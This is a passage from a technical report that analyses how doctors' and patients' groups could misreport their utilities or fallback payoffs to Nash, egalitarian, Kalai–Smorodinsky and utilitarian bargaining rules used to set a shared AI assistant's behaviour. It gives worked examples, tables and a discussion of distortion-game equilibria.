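- The egalitarian rule makes the reported gains equal, so u₂ = u₁ − 0.3. Substituting this into the frontier gives 2u₁² − 0.6u₁ − 0.91 = 0, and u₁ = 0.841.
- The Nash rule maximizes (u₁ − 0.3) × √(1 − u₁²). Setting the derivative to zero gives 2u₁² − 0.3u₁ − 1 = 0, and u₁ = 0.786.
- For Kalai–Smorodinsky, the doctors' ideal payoff is still 1. The patients' ideal payoff falls to √(1 − 0.3²) = 0.954, because the doctors now have to get at least 0.3. Equal fractions require (u₁ − 0.3)/0.7 = u₂/0.954, and with the frontier this gives u₁ = 0.769.

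The doctors' true fallback is still 0, so these figures are also their true payoffs.

| Rule | Doctors' payoff | Doctors' gain from lying | Patients' payoff | Caution setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian | 0.841 | 0.134 | 0.541 | 0.71 |
| Nash | 0.786 | 0.079 | 0.618 | 0.62 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 0.769 | 0.062 | 0.639 | 0.59 |

The doctors gain most from the lie under the egalitarian rule because that rule does not depend on how much the patients lose when the doctors gain more. At the honest agreement, a small gain for the doctors reduces the patients' payoff by the same amount. Once the doctors have 0.841, the patients would lose about 1.55 units for each further unit the doctors gained. The Nash product reflects this rising loss, so it gives the doctors less. Under Kalai–Smorodinsky, the doctors' claim partly works against them because it reduces their greatest possible gain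 from 1 to 0.7. Each side then receives 67% of its greatest possible gain, which is 0.954 for the patients.

On a straight frontier with slope −1, such as u₁ + u₂ = 1, an extra unit for one group always costs the other exactly one unit, and the three rules agree. They all give

u₁ = (1 + d₁ − d₂)/2

A claim of 0.3 then raises the doctors' payoff from 0.5 to 0.65 under every rule, so they gain half of whatever they add to their claimed fallback. The same formula produced the settings in the first table.

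The ranking on the curved frontier isn't a general ranking of the rules, because the egalitarian figure depends on the common scale. If that scale counted the doctors' utilities at half their value, the egalitarian solution would already give them 0.894 under honest reporting, and the same lie would add only 0.052. That is less than they gain under either of the other two rules, whose solutions don't change with the scale.

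### When the claims leave nothing to agree on

A party gains more from a larger lie, up to a point. If the doctors claim a no-agreement payoff of 0.9 on the curved frontier and the patients honestly report 0, the doctors get at least 0.96 under every rule. The chance that the patients are also claiming more than 0 should hold the doctors back.

On the straight frontier, an agreement exists only if the two claims add up to 1 or less. Suppose the patients claim 0.4. The doctors' payoff rises with their own claim until both reach 0.6. If they claim 0.61, no agreement satisfies both reports, and they get their true fallback of 0. Their best claim is therefore 0.6, and by the same reasoning 0.4 is the patients' best claim against it. Any two claims that add up to 1 are therefore an equilibrium, whether they are 0.5 and 0.5 or 0.9 and 0.1. (This requires the rule to choose agreement over disagreement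 when the claims add up to exactly 1, even though the only agreement left offers neither group a reported gain. Slightly lower claims avoid the problem.) Both groups claiming 1 is also an equilibrium, since neither can get a beneficial agreement by lowering only its own claim.

The bargaining rule now plays almost no role. Each group effectively names the payoff it wants and gets it if the two demands are compatible. This is the demand game from Nash's *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953), except that the rule here divides any unclaimed utility, whereas in Nash's game nobody gets it. Binmore and colleagues describe the same pattern of equilibria, in which every efficient agreement at least as good for both players as the status quo can be an equilibrium outcome, and other equilibria end in disagreement.

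With so many equilibria, two groups can easily aim for different ones. *Back to Bargaining Basics* (Rasmusen, 2020) mentions equilibria in which players randomize, for example between demanding 30% and 70% of the total. Each player must demand 30% with probability 3/7 to make both demands equally attractive to the other. About a third of the time, both players then demand 70% and get nothing.

Nash responded by supposing that the players are slightly unsure which pairs of demands are feasible. The risk then rises gradually with the size of a demand, and as the uncertainty shrinks, the equilibria that can lead to agreement converge on the Nash solution. For the two associations this would mean an even split, as if both had been honest. Rasmusen gets the same split from a model in which players choose how tough to be, and any toughness raises the risk of breakdown. The player with the larger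 share has more to lose, so has less reason to be tough. Toughness can still do harm when the split is even. In Rasmusen's first example the talks break down half the time, so the players lose half the total on average. In variants where the risk rises steeply enough with toughness, the chance of breakdown can be made as small as one likes.

A group that is unsure of the other's claim usually does best by lying moderately. Suppose the doctors think the patients' claim is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If the doctors claim c, they reach an agreement with probability 1 − c, and their average payoff is (1 − c)(1 + 3c)/4. An honest claim of 0 always leads to an agreement and gives them 0.25 on average. Their best claim is 1/3, which raises the average to 0.33 but prevents an agreement a third of the time.

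This reasoning relies on a real penalty for incompatible claims. Ali (2026), in *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, tested a procedure with such a penalty. A language model played the representatives of three groups. One requested a plan, another made a single offer, and all three voted. Any "no" vote gave every group its fallback payoff. In 60 games with Qwen3-Next-80B, offers that benefited everyone passed only 6 times. Showing the proposer how many groups would gain from each plan raised this to 31. The voters approved all 37 offers that benefited everyone, and representatives voted no all 83 times an offer would have lost their group points.

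The representatives therefore enforced their fallbacks strictly, and talks often failed even though nobody had to guess what the fallbacks were. Ali's study did not involve inflated claims, but a representative instructed to defend an inflated fallback in the same way would also veto some offers that would have helped its group.

### Raising the fallback for real

A group can also improve its true fallback, which raises its honest report. Suppose the doctors spend the equivalent of 0.1 on a prototype that raises the value of their own assistant from 0 to 0.3. On the straight frontier, their payoff from the agreement rises from 0.5 to 0.65, a net gain of 0.05 after subtracting the 0.1 they spent. The patients lose 0.15, and nobody uses the prototype once the groups agree. Falsely claiming a fallback of 0.3 would have moved the policy just as far without the spending, but the doctors would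 have had no prototype to use if the talks failed.

A developer might catch a false report by asking for evidence, but the prototype would pass any check. Auditing reported fallbacks therefore encourages groups to spend money on real ones, which may be more wasteful than lying.

Nash's 1953 paper extended his theory to threats, and Binmore and colleagues describe the extended game. Each player first makes a binding threat about what it will do if the talks fail. The two threats determine the disagreement payoffs, and the players then bargain with those payoffs as the fallback. The game has at least one equilibrium, and all its equilibria lead to the same agreement.

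On the straight frontier, only the difference between the fallbacks matters, so damaging the other side's alternative works as well as improving one's own. In the earlier case where each association could build its own assistant, the fallbacks were 0.4 for the doctors and 0.2 for the patients. The doctors might threaten to withhold clinical data from any rival assistant. Carrying out the threat would reduce the patients' fallback to 0 and, because the dispute would hurt the doctors too, the doctors' fallback to 0.3. The threat would therefore leave both sides worse off if they failed to agree, but it would raise the doctors' payoff from an agreement from 0.60 to 0.65.

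Such a threat works only if the doctors would have to carry it out, because once the talks had failed they would prefer not to. Binmore and colleagues stress that Nash's result requires binding threats. *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats* (Abreu and Pearce, 2015) applies similar reasoning to parties who deal with each other repeatedly and can sign contracts, and finds that enforcement is much less of a problem for them. Groups that renegotiate an assistant's behavior with every new version might be in that position.

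Even a real alternative doesn't always strengthen a negotiator. Binmore and colleagues distinguish between walking out to take the best option elsewhere, which ends the talks, and an impasse in which talks drag on without result. In their model of alternating offers, the option to walk out makes no difference unless it is worth more than the player would get by staying. If two equally patient groups would otherwise settle at about 0.5 each, an outside option worth 0.3 adds nothing because a threat to leave for it isn't credible, while one worth 0.6 raises its owner's share to 0.6.

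A formula that treats the same options as disagreement payoffs would give 0.65 and 0.80. By that standard, a developer who uses "each group builds its own" as the disagreement payoff rewards modest exaggerations that a human negotiator could safely ignore.

### When only the group knows its fallback

Nash's *The Bargaining Problem* assumes that each party fully knows the other's tastes and preferences, which leaves no room for inflated claims about the payoff from having no agreement. *Two-Person Bargaining when the Disagreement Point is Private Information* (van Damme and Lang, 2022) relaxes just one part of this assumption by making each party's disagreement payoff private. Both parties still know what every possible agreement is worth to each of them, and that some agreement is better for both than none.

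They find that if the parties' fallbacks are statistically independent, no procedure can meet three conditions: it is efficient, always reaching an agreement that no other could improve on for both parties; it responds to the fallbacks that the parties report; and honesty is each party's best reply to honesty from the other. If claiming a strong fallback got the doctors a better policy on average, with no added chance of disagreement, doctors with a weak fallback would make the same claim. The result holds for any number of parties and any shape of frontier.

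Van Damme and Lang show that two parties on a straight frontier do no better when their fallbacks are related, as long as every combination of fallbacks is possible. This holds even if the doctors tend to have a strong alternative when the patients have a weak one, so that the patients' own position is evidence about the doctors' claim. Every agreement on such a frontier divides the same total, so the reports form a game in which one party's gain is the other's loss. Each party can guarantee itself a certain average payoff in that game whatever its fallback, and neither can expect more unless the other gets less than its own guarantee.

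The impossibility result has exceptions. On a bent frontier, van Damme and Lang construct an efficient procedure that gives one kind of party about 0.75 on average and another about 0.58, but it needs at least three possible types on each side and nearly perfect negative correlation between the parties' situations. They also find an exception with three parties. Both cases could occur with a shared assistant, since risk-averse groups have a curved frontier and there may be many groups. But to use either exception, the developer would need to know how the groups' fallbacks are related.

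A procedure can take fallbacks into account if it sometimes ends talks without agreement. Suppose everyone knows that the patients' fallback is 0, while the doctors' may be 0 or 0.3, and the frontier is straight. The doctors get 0.5 if they report 0 and 0.65 if they report 0.3. To deter doctors whose fallback is 0 from claiming 0.3, the procedure must break off talks at least 23% of the time after that claim, which reduces their average payoff from lying to 0.77 × 0.65, or about 0.5. Doctors whose fallback really is 0.3 will still report it, and they get 0.57 on average. Nearly a quarter of their negotiations fail, even though an agreement could have left both sides better off.

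Requiring fairness can make the loss much larger. Van Damme and Lang consider procedures that give both parties the same expected gain over their fallbacks (the egalitarian ideal), in a setting where the parties can also pay each other. If fallbacks are independent, any such procedure ends in disagreement unless both parties have the lowest possible fallback. If the parties have no money to transfer, neither gains anything.

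Other fields have models of the same problem. *Informational Effects in Conflict Escalation* (2026) cites Fearon's 1995 argument that private information and incentives to misrepresent it can lead rational states to war. In computer science, *Policy Abstraction and Nash Refinement in Tree-Exploiting PSRO* (2025) uses a game in which two players divide a set of items, and each has a private outside offer that it receives if they fail to agree. Players can reveal whether their offer is high or low, or keep quiet, so they can hide a weak offer but can't claim a strong one they don't have.

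Van Damme and Lang doubt that parties would stick to a procedure that sometimes breaks off the talks. If the parties know that an agreement would be better for both, they will want to reopen negotiations. A health service that had promised to withdraw its assistant after incompatible claims would face the same pressure from both associations and its patients. Groups that expect the service to give way risk much less by claiming too much.

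## Misreporting which behaviors a group values, and what each rule lets it gain

A group can be honest about gambles and its fallback and still get a better policy by lying about which behaviors it values. One simple lie is to rate a compromise poorly when the group would be fairly happy with it. Kleine Buening and colleagues use this lie in two small examples, one for each of the early proposals for training on several groups' preferences.

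In both examples, a labeler's utility for an answer is a weighted sum of the answer's features. For the health assistant, the two features could be how plain an answer is and how firmly it refers the person to a clinic. A balanced answer scores 1/2 on both. A blunt answer scores 3/4 on plainness and 0 on referral. The patients care only about plainness, so their true weights are (1, 0), and they value the balanced answer at 1/2 and the blunt one at 3/4.

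In the example for MaxMin-RLHF, the other labeler, here the doctors, puts a weight of 1/2 on each feature, and so values the balanced answer at 1/2 and the blunt one at 3/8. With honest reports, the worst-off group gets 1/2 from the balanced answer and 3/8 from the blunt one, so the method picks the balanced answer. Now suppose the patients report weights of (1, −1), as if they disliked referrals, although they don't mind them. Their reported value for the balanced answer falls to 0. The blunt answer now looks better for the worst-off group, so the method picks it, and the patients' true payoff rises from 1/2 to 3/4.

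The patients' annotators can tell this lie with little change in their behavior. Under the Bradley–Terry model, honest patients would prefer the blunt answer 56% of the time, and the false weights imply that they would prefer it 68% of the time.

The example assumes that the method picks a single answer. If it could randomize, it would respond to the same false report with the blunt answer 57% of the time, and the patients would get 0.64. They would still gain from lying, but only a little over half as much.

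The other example uses the version of Zhong and colleagues' method that maximizes average utility. This time the doctors care only about referral, so they value the balanced answer at 1/2 and the blunt one at 0. If everyone reports honestly, the totals are 1 for the balanced answer and 3/4 for the blunt one. If the patients tell the same lie as before, the totals become 1/2 and 3/4, so the blunt answer wins. The patients' utility again rises from 1/2 to 3/4, and the doctors' falls from 1/2 to 0.

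### The same lie under four rules

This second example can also be used to test the three bargaining rules. The figures below were calculated for this report from the rules' definitions. Let q be the probability of a blunt answer, and let no agreement be worth 0 to both groups. The patients' true payoff is 1/2 + q/4, and the doctors' is (1 − q)/2. When the patients lie, their payoff appears to be only 3q/4.

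- The utilitarian rule maximizes the sum. With honest reports this is 1 − q/4, so q = 0. With the lie it is 1/2 + q/4, so q = 1.
- The Nash product with honest reports is (1/2 + q/4) × (1 − q)/2, which falls as q rises, so q = 0. With the lie it is (3q/4) × (1 − q)/2, which peaks at q = 1/2.
- Under the egalitarian rule, honest reports give q = 0, because the doctors are never better off than the patients and any blunt answers would hurt them. With the lie, the rule sets 3q/4 = (1 − q)/2, so q = 2/5.
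- For Kalai–Smorodinsky, the ideal payoffs are 3/4 for the patients and 1/2 for the doctors, with or without the lie. Honest reports give (1/2 + q/4)/(3/4) = 1 − q, so q = 1/4. With the lie the condition is q = 1 − q, so q = 1/2.

| Rule | Patients, honest | Patients, lying | Patients' gain | Doctors before the lie | Doctors after it | Doctors' loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
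| Nash | 0.50 | 0.625 | 0.125 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Egalitarian | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 0.5625 | 0.625 | 0.0625 | 0.375 | 0.25 | 0.125 |

Under every rule, the doctors lose twice what the patients gain, because each time a blunt answer replaces a balanced one, the doctors lose 1/2 and the patients gain 1/4. The patients benefit from lying because they still value the balanced answers they claimed to find worthless. Under the Nash rule, they get a balanced answer half of the time, and each one is worth 1/2 to them.

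The patients gain least from misreporting under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule because its outcome under honest reports already favored them. With the false report, it selects the same policy as the Nash rule, so the smaller gain does not come from handling the false report better.

One example isn't enough to rank these four rules, because a small change to the lie reorders them. Suppose the patients also report their preferences at a fifth of their strength, with weights of (0.2, −0.2). The utilitarian rule goes back to the balanced answer, so the lie gains nothing. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky results stay the same because those rules don't depend on the scale of the reported preferences. The egalitarian rule now gives the blunt answer 77% of the time, which raises the patients' payoff to 0.69 and cuts the doctors' to 0.12.

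### Exaggerating and understating the size of one's gains

The egalitarian rule favors whichever group appears to gain least, so a group benefits from understating all its gains. Take a caution setting that is worth t to the doctors and 1 − t to the patients. If the doctors multiply everything they report by c, the rule sets ct = 1 − t, and

t = 1/(1 + c)

Honest reports give a setting of 0.5. Halving the reported values raises it to 0.67, and reporting a tenth of them raises it to 0.91. Aziz and Brown (2020), in *Random Assignment Under Bi-Valued Utilities*, find the same weakness in lotteries that allocate items. A person with scaled-down utilities dominates the outcome under leximin, the egalitarian rule with its tie-breaks, but scaling down has no effect under a rule that maximizes the product of utilities.

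Annotators can understate their group's gains by answering almost at random. Suppose each association has a true utility gap of 2 between its preferred style and the other one, and the designer sets the less-liked style at zero for both. If both groups label honestly, their annotators choose their preferred style 88% of the time, and the egalitarian rule splits the questions evenly. If the patients' annotators choose their preferred style only 62% of the time, their fitted gap falls to 0.5. The rule then sets 0.5p = 2(1 − p), where p is the share of questions answered in the patients' style, so the patients get their style on 80% of questions. To the developer, the patients' labels would look much like those of careless annotators, or of people with only a weak preference.

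A rule that adds up utilities rewards exaggeration, which can harm the group far more than it helps the liar. Kleine Buening and colleagues show this with an example in which the rule chooses between two answers and one labeler disagrees with all the others. The others like the first answer, which gives the dissenter nothing. The second answer gives the dissenter a tiny benefit and the others nothing, but it scores very high on a feature that nobody cares about. The dissenter claims to care about that feature as strongly as the rule allows. The rule then switches to the second answer, and total welfare falls from nearly its maximum to almost zero.

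The bargaining rules would respond quite differently to this report. The dissenter truthfully reports a value of zero for the first answer, so the lie only inflates its one positive value. That change doesn't affect the outcome under Nash or Kalai–Smorodinsky. Under the egalitarian rule the lie would backfire, because a labeler with tiny gains already gets most of the weight and would lose this advantage by exaggerating them.

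### Overstating the best case

The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution divides each group's gain by its greatest possible gain. This protects against lies about scale, but it gives groups a reason to lie about their greatest possible gain.

In the earlier example of three ways to answer a question about a worrying symptom, the patients want the assistant to suggest a diagnosis, the doctors want it to refer the person to a clinic, and both value a description of the possible causes at 0.6. Each group values its favorite at 1, and the other group's favorite and no agreement at 0. With truthful reports, all three rules choose the description. If the doctors instead claim that a referral is worth 1.2 to them, the description appears to give them only half of their greatest possible gain, compared with 60% for the patients. Kalai–Smorodinsky evens this out by choosing a referral 9% of the time and the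 description otherwise. The doctors' true payoff rises from 0.60 to 0.64, and the patients' falls to 0.55.

The Nash and egalitarian solutions stay at the description. Of the three rules, the lie affects only Kalai–Smorodinsky here, although that rule had the smallest gain in the four-rule table.

Under Nash's rule, options that wouldn't win don't affect the outcome, so a claim about one matters only if it makes a different policy win. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule uses each group's best option even when that option doesn't win. *Rational Bargaining* (2026) notes that the two solutions share only a weaker version of Nash's independence from losing options. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, applies bargaining theory to agents too far apart to communicate, and lists a version of this independence that suits Kalai–Smorodinsky. It requires the ratio between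 the groups' ideal payoffs to stay the same, but the doctors have changed that ratio. Kalai–Smorodinsky credits a group for an improvement in its best option, whether the improvement is real or pretended.

Since Kalai–Smorodinsky ignores units, reporting 1.2 for a referral and 0.6 for the description is the same as reporting 1 and 0.5. The doctors could therefore reach the same result by understating the value of the description. But if they claim more than 1.5 for a referral, the description no longer looks efficient, because a policy that gives a diagnosis 60% of the time and a referral otherwise would be worth the same 0.6 to the patients and would appear to give the doctors more than 0.6. Kalai–Smorodinsky and Nash then drop the description and choose an even coin toss between diagnosis and referral. This gives the doctors 0.5, less than the 0.6 they would have received by reporting honestly.

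### Registering as two groups

The Nash product has one factor for each group, so it gives more influence to preferences that appear more than once. With linear utilities on a setting x from 0 to 1, two groups get a product of x × (1 − x), which peaks at 1/2. If the doctors register as two associations with identical preferences, the product becomes

x × x × (1 − x)

which peaks at 2/3. In an earlier example, an insurer who agreed with the doctors had the same effect, but here nobody new has joined. With m registrations, the setting is m/(m + 1), so three give 0.75 and nine give 0.9. Copies make no difference to the egalitarian or Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions, because the smallest gain or fraction is the same however many groups share it.

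A developer may want to keep this sensitivity to how many players share a preference. *Fair mixing* (Aziz, Bogomolnaia and Moulin, 2017) studies lotteries over outcomes that everyone shares, where each voter either likes or dislikes each outcome. The Nash rule guarantees that if 10% of voters have identical tastes, they like the outcome at least 10% of the time. The egalitarian rule treats the bloc as one voter, so once one member has voted, the others have no reason to. Treutlein criticizes Kalai–Smorodinsky for the same insensitivity to numbers, using a case where three players divide a surplus and two of them want the same thing. Those two get half of the surplus under Kalai–Smorodinsky and two thirds under Nash, which Treutlein considers right because there are two of them. Whether the larger share is fair depends on whether both players are real or one was invented to obtain it, which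 the formula cannot determine.

Ignoring exact copies doesn't stop a group from registering twice with slightly different preferences. Suppose the doctors like referrals to a clinic and referrals to a nurse's phone line equally, and the patients like only diagnoses. As one group, the doctors get a referral half the time under all three rules. If they register as two groups, one claiming to like only clinics and the other only the phone line, each of the three registered groups gets its favorite a third of the time, so the doctors get a referral two thirds of the time.

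The Nash rule has a direct remedy, a weighted version described by Treutlein in which each gain has an exponent. If the developer gives each association a total weight of 1, divided among any subgroups, the doctors return to one half in both examples. But the developer then has to decide how much weight each association deserves, which the registrations were supposed to determine.

### How much the honest group can lose

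When there are two groups and only one lies, the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules still give the honest group a payoff at least midway between its disagreement payoff and its ideal payoff.

The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives both groups the largest equal fraction of their greatest possible gains. That fraction is at least 1/2, because the groups could toss a coin between the doctors' best acceptable agreement and the patients' best acceptable agreement, which would give each group at least half of its greatest possible gain on average.

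For Nash, write g₁ and g₂ for the gains at the solution. Any other feasible gains h₁ and h₂ must satisfy

h₁/g₁ + h₂/g₂ ≤ 2

If some agreement broke this inequality, moving slightly toward it would raise one group's gain by a larger percentage than it lowered the other's, so the product of the gains would rise. Let h₁ be the first group's greatest possible gain. The second group's gain h₂ can't be negative, so h₁ is at most 2g₁, and the Nash solution gives the first group at least half of h₁. Gómez proves this with a line touching the frontier at the Nash point. He describes the result as a partial protection against an opponent's misreports and credits Sobel with recognizing its importance for misreporting. With n groups, the same arguments guarantee each group only 1/n of its greatest possible gain. Fake registrations raise n, so they weaken this protection as well.

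In the four-rule table, the doctors' ideal payoff is 0.5, and the patients' lie leaves the doctors with 0.25 under both Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky. This is the guaranteed minimum, so the patients couldn't lower the doctors' payoff further by reporting a stronger dislike, as long as they don't claim to prefer no agreement.

The egalitarian rule has no such minimum. If the doctors multiply their reports by a factor c below 1, the honest patients get c/(1 + c), which the doctors can bring as close to zero as they like by choosing a smaller c. Rescaling every group's reports to run from 0 to 1 would create a minimum, but it would also turn the rule into Kalai–Smorodinsky.

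The guarantee protects an honest group less when the honest outcome would have been far above it. If two groups disagree over two behaviors and no compromise is available, the honest outcome is an even split, and a group that lies about the behaviors can take something from the honest group only by claiming that one of the behaviors is worse than no agreement. The honest group has more to lose when the groups care about different things.

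*Lindahl Equilibrium as a Collective Choice Rule* (Gul and Pesendorfer, 2020) gives an example in which two people divide a chocolate cake and a peanut butter cake, and one of them is allergic to peanuts. In the equivalent case for the assistant, patients and doctors each want their own style of answer to questions about diet and medication. The patients care equally about both topics, and the doctors care only about medication. If both groups report honestly, the Nash rule gives the patients their style on diet and the doctors theirs on medication. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives the patients their style on diet and on a third of the medication questions.

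The patients can gain here by understating how much they care about diet, which they will win anyway because nobody else wants it. For example, they could claim that diet makes up only a tenth of their concern.

| Rule | Patients, honest | Patients, lying | Doctors before the lie | Doctors after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 0.50 | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.56 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.53 |

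The doctors are guaranteed at least 0.5 under both rules, and the patients' lie brings them most of the way down to that minimum. They lose more under Nash because they had everything they wanted before the lie. The lie would be hard to expose, since the patients still truthfully report what they like and misstate only how much one topic matters compared with another.

The guarantee also has a gap that a liar can exploit. The honest group's ideal payoff depends on the liar's report, because it leaves out any agreement that the liar claims is worse than none. Return to a choice between diagnoses and referrals, with no compromise available. If both groups are honest, each gets its favorite half the time. Now let the doctors value a referral at 1 and claim that a diagnosis is worse than having no assistant, with a value of −1. The rule can only consider policies with at least as many referrals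 as diagnoses. The patients' ideal payoff falls from 1 to 1/2, and their guaranteed minimum falls from 1/2 to 1/4. Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky both give them exactly 1/4. If the doctors claim −c, the patients get

1 / (2(1 + c))

which is 1/8 for a claim of −3 and 1/20 for −9.

On the doctors' own scale, this is the same as reporting an inflated fallback, and it carries the same risk that no agreement will satisfy both groups. A developer could prevent this misreport by counting no agreement as equal to the behavior each group likes least. But then a group that truly would rather have no assistant than a dangerous one could not report that preference.

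### When groups can only approve or disapprove

Many of these lies misstate how strongly a group values a behavior, so a developer might ask only which behaviors the group likes. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) considers a limiting case in which labelers always choose the answer they prefer, so they can misreport only the direction of a preference. In that limit, ordinary RLHF approaches a rule that decides each issue by a separate vote and is strategyproof, meaning that no one can gain by misreporting.

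Groups can still gain by lying to bargaining rules, even with such simple reports. In an example from Aziz and colleagues, the insurer could approve of the clinic and the phone line, the doctors of the clinic only, and the patients of diagnoses only. The egalitarian rule gives the clinic and diagnoses half the time each. If the insurer claims to approve only of the phone line, each of the three behaviors gets a third. Because the insurer actually approves of both the clinic and the phone line, its payoff rises from 1/2 to 2/3, while the doctors and the patients each fall from 1/2 to 1/3. The Nash rule would have given the insurer 2/3 for an honest report, so this lie gains nothing there.

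Aziz and colleagues prove that no one can gain by lying under the egalitarian rule if people can't use the outcomes they claim to dislike. A chess club can meet this condition by turning a member away on Tuesdays if she said she couldn't come then. The developer of a shared assistant can't meet it, because it has no way to stop an insurer from benefiting from clinic referrals that the insurer claimed to dislike.

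In all these examples, the misreporting group still names its true favorite, or one of them if it has several. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) proves that naming a true favorite is a group's best choice under a method that gives groups influence in proportion to their size, provided each group cares only about how often its top choice appears. But under Nash bargaining, a group can gain by pretending to approve of a behavior it doesn't want.

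Aziz and Brown prove this for five people who each receive one of five items by lottery. Each person values each item at 0 or 1. The first two people want only item 1, the next two want only item 2, and the fifth wants the other three items. Each person's disagreement payoff is what they would get if every item were equally likely, which is 1/5 for someone who wants one item. With honest reports, the second person gets item 1 with probability 1/2.

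She now claims to like item 2 as well, which doubles her reported fallback to 2/5. The Nash solution gives her and her three rivals equal gains over their fallbacks. Together the four want two items, and their fallbacks add up to 1, so each gains 1/4. The rivals end up with 9/20 each. By her reported preferences, she gets 13/20, from an 11/20 chance of item 1 and a 1/10 chance of item 2. She doesn't actually value item 2, so her true payoff is 11/20, up from 1/2. Nash bargaining is therefore not strategyproof even when every utility is 0 or 1.

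This proof depends entirely on the disagreement payoffs. Aziz and Brown also show that no one can gain by lying in this setting if the rule maximizes the product of the utilities themselves, which amounts to setting every fallback at zero. They expect their negative result to hold for other disagreement points, but zero must be an exception. A developer who computes fallbacks from the reported preferences, which may seem neutral, creates an opportunity to gain by lying that a fixed fallback would not.

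The items in this example are private, but an AI policy is shared. For shared outcomes, Aziz and colleagues prove that a voter can gain by feigning approval under the Nash rule, even when every fallback is zero. Their proof uses four outcomes and 860 voters, and a computer search found a case with 36 voters. They don't establish the minimum number of voters, so it isn't clear whether two or three associations could gain this way when their fallbacks are fixed.

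## What happens when every group misreports

In most of the examples so far, one group lies and the others tell the truth. But if a formula rewards lying, every group can work that out, and each has to choose its report knowing that the others may be lying too. The lies might cancel out or leave everyone worse off. Economists study this situation with a model called the distortion game. Gómez credits its first use to Kurz, who applied it to a game about taxation.

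### How the game works

Kıbrıs sets the game out in a form that covers any number of parties:

1. Each party reports a utility function. The function must be concave and must never fall as the party gets more of a good, but otherwise it need not resemble the truth.
2. Each party also names an outcome, which matters only if there is a tie.
3. The bargaining rule treats the reports as true and computes the utility each party should get. Several outcomes may produce exactly those reported utilities. If the average of the named outcomes is one of them, it becomes the agreement. Otherwise a default applies.
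4. Each party values the agreement by its true utility function.

In a Nash equilibrium of this game, no party can gain by changing only its own report. Sobel (1981), in *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem*, showed that reports form an equilibrium exactly when each party gets the outcome it truly likes best among those it could bring about with some report of its own, given the other parties' reports.

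### Dividing a single good

In his survey of bargaining theory, Kıbrıs models the tariff negotiation as a small distortion game under the Nash rule. The same numbers apply to the caution setting t, which the doctors want high and the patients want low.

| | Patients report 1 − t | Patients report √(1 − t) | Patients report 2(1 − t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors report t | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Doctors report √t | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.33 |

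The doctors do better in the top row whatever the patients report, and the patients do better in either outer column than in the middle one. Both groups therefore report straight lines, which gives a setting of 0.5. Crawford and Varian showed that a straight line remains the best report when every concave function is allowed, so the parties split a single good equally whatever their true attitudes to risk.

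If both groups are equally risk-averse, the lies cancel out, because honest reports would also have given 0.5. The lies change the setting when the groups' attitudes to risk differ. Suppose the doctors' true utility is the fourth root of t and the patients' is 1 − t. Honest reports give a setting of 0.2. If both groups report straight lines, the setting is 0.5, which raises the doctors' true payoff from 0.67 to 0.84 and lowers the patients' from 0.8 to 0.5. The lie arguably improves the outcome, since few people would defend a setting of 0.2 on the ground that doctors dislike gambles. But attitudes to risk no longer have any effect, even though the Nash rule is designed to take them into account.

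Kalai–Smorodinsky also gives 0.5 here, since a straight line is again each group's best report. The egalitarian rule has no equilibrium if groups can choose their own units, because either group can always gain by shrinking its reported utilities further.

A developer could not detect these lies from the reports alone. *Self-optimality and efficiency in utility distortion games* (1992) calls reports self-optimal if they would also be an equilibrium for groups that really had those preferences, and uses this idea to characterize the efficient equilibria of a bargaining game. The two straight lines are self-optimal, since groups that are truly indifferent to risk would submit them too.

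The equal split also depends on the requirement that reports be concave. Gómez drops this requirement and uses a coin toss for the whole good when the reported feasible set isn't convex. Any efficient division can then be an equilibrium if both parties truly like it at least as much as the coin toss. If the true utilities are √t and √(1 − t), that includes every setting from 0.25 to 0.75. The order of reporting also matters. If the doctors commit first to a report that reaches half its maximum only at 0.75, the patients have to accept 0.75 or face the coin toss.

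### Dividing several goods

With several goods, groups can also lie about which goods they prefer, and no single report is best against every combination of reports the others might submit. Sobel's 1981 theorem describes equilibria for this case in terms of a market.

In a competitive allocation from equal incomes, two parties receive equal numbers of tokens, each buys the bundle it likes best at posted prices, and the purchases exactly use up the supply. It is called a constrained competitive allocation if neither party may ask for more of a good than exists. Neither party envies the other's bundle, because each could have bought it.

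Sobel proved that every constrained competitive allocation from equal incomes, calculated from the true utilities, is an equilibrium outcome of the distortion game. The theorem covers a class of rules that includes Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky. According to Kıbrıs, rules in this class must be efficient, treat symmetric parties alike, give the same outcome whatever the units of utility, and satisfy symmetric monotonicity. Gómez equates symmetric monotonicity with guaranteeing each party at least half of its greatest reported gain. The egalitarian rule falls outside the class because it depends on the units of utility.

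The earlier dispute over diet and medication questions illustrates the equilibrium. The goods are the shares of each topic that the assistant answers in a group's preferred style. The patients still care equally about the two topics, but the doctors now put a tenth of their weight on diet and the rest on medication. Each group has 0.5 tokens, and the prices are 0.3 for all the diet questions and 0.7 for all the medication questions. The patients buy all the diet questions and spend their remaining 0.2 on 29% of the medication questions. The doctors spend all their tokens on the other 71%.

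In the matching equilibrium, both groups report the market prices as their preference weights, 0.3 on diet and 0.7 on medication. The patients therefore understate their concern about diet, and the doctors overstate theirs. Under the rule, all splits that give each group a reported utility of 0.5 now tie. Both groups name the market outcome, so they get it.

The patients cannot do better by changing their report. The rule guarantees the doctors at least half of their greatest reported gain, so the doctors' share must be worth at least 0.5 at these prices. That leaves the patients with a share worth at most 0.5, and they already have the best bundle they could buy for that amount. The same argument applies to the doctors.

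Other prices also work, as long as the price of diet is between 0.1 and 0.5.

| Price of diet | Patients' share of diet | Patients' share of medication | Patients' true payoff | Doctors' true payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% | 0% | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 0.3 | 100% | 29% | 0.64 | 0.64 |
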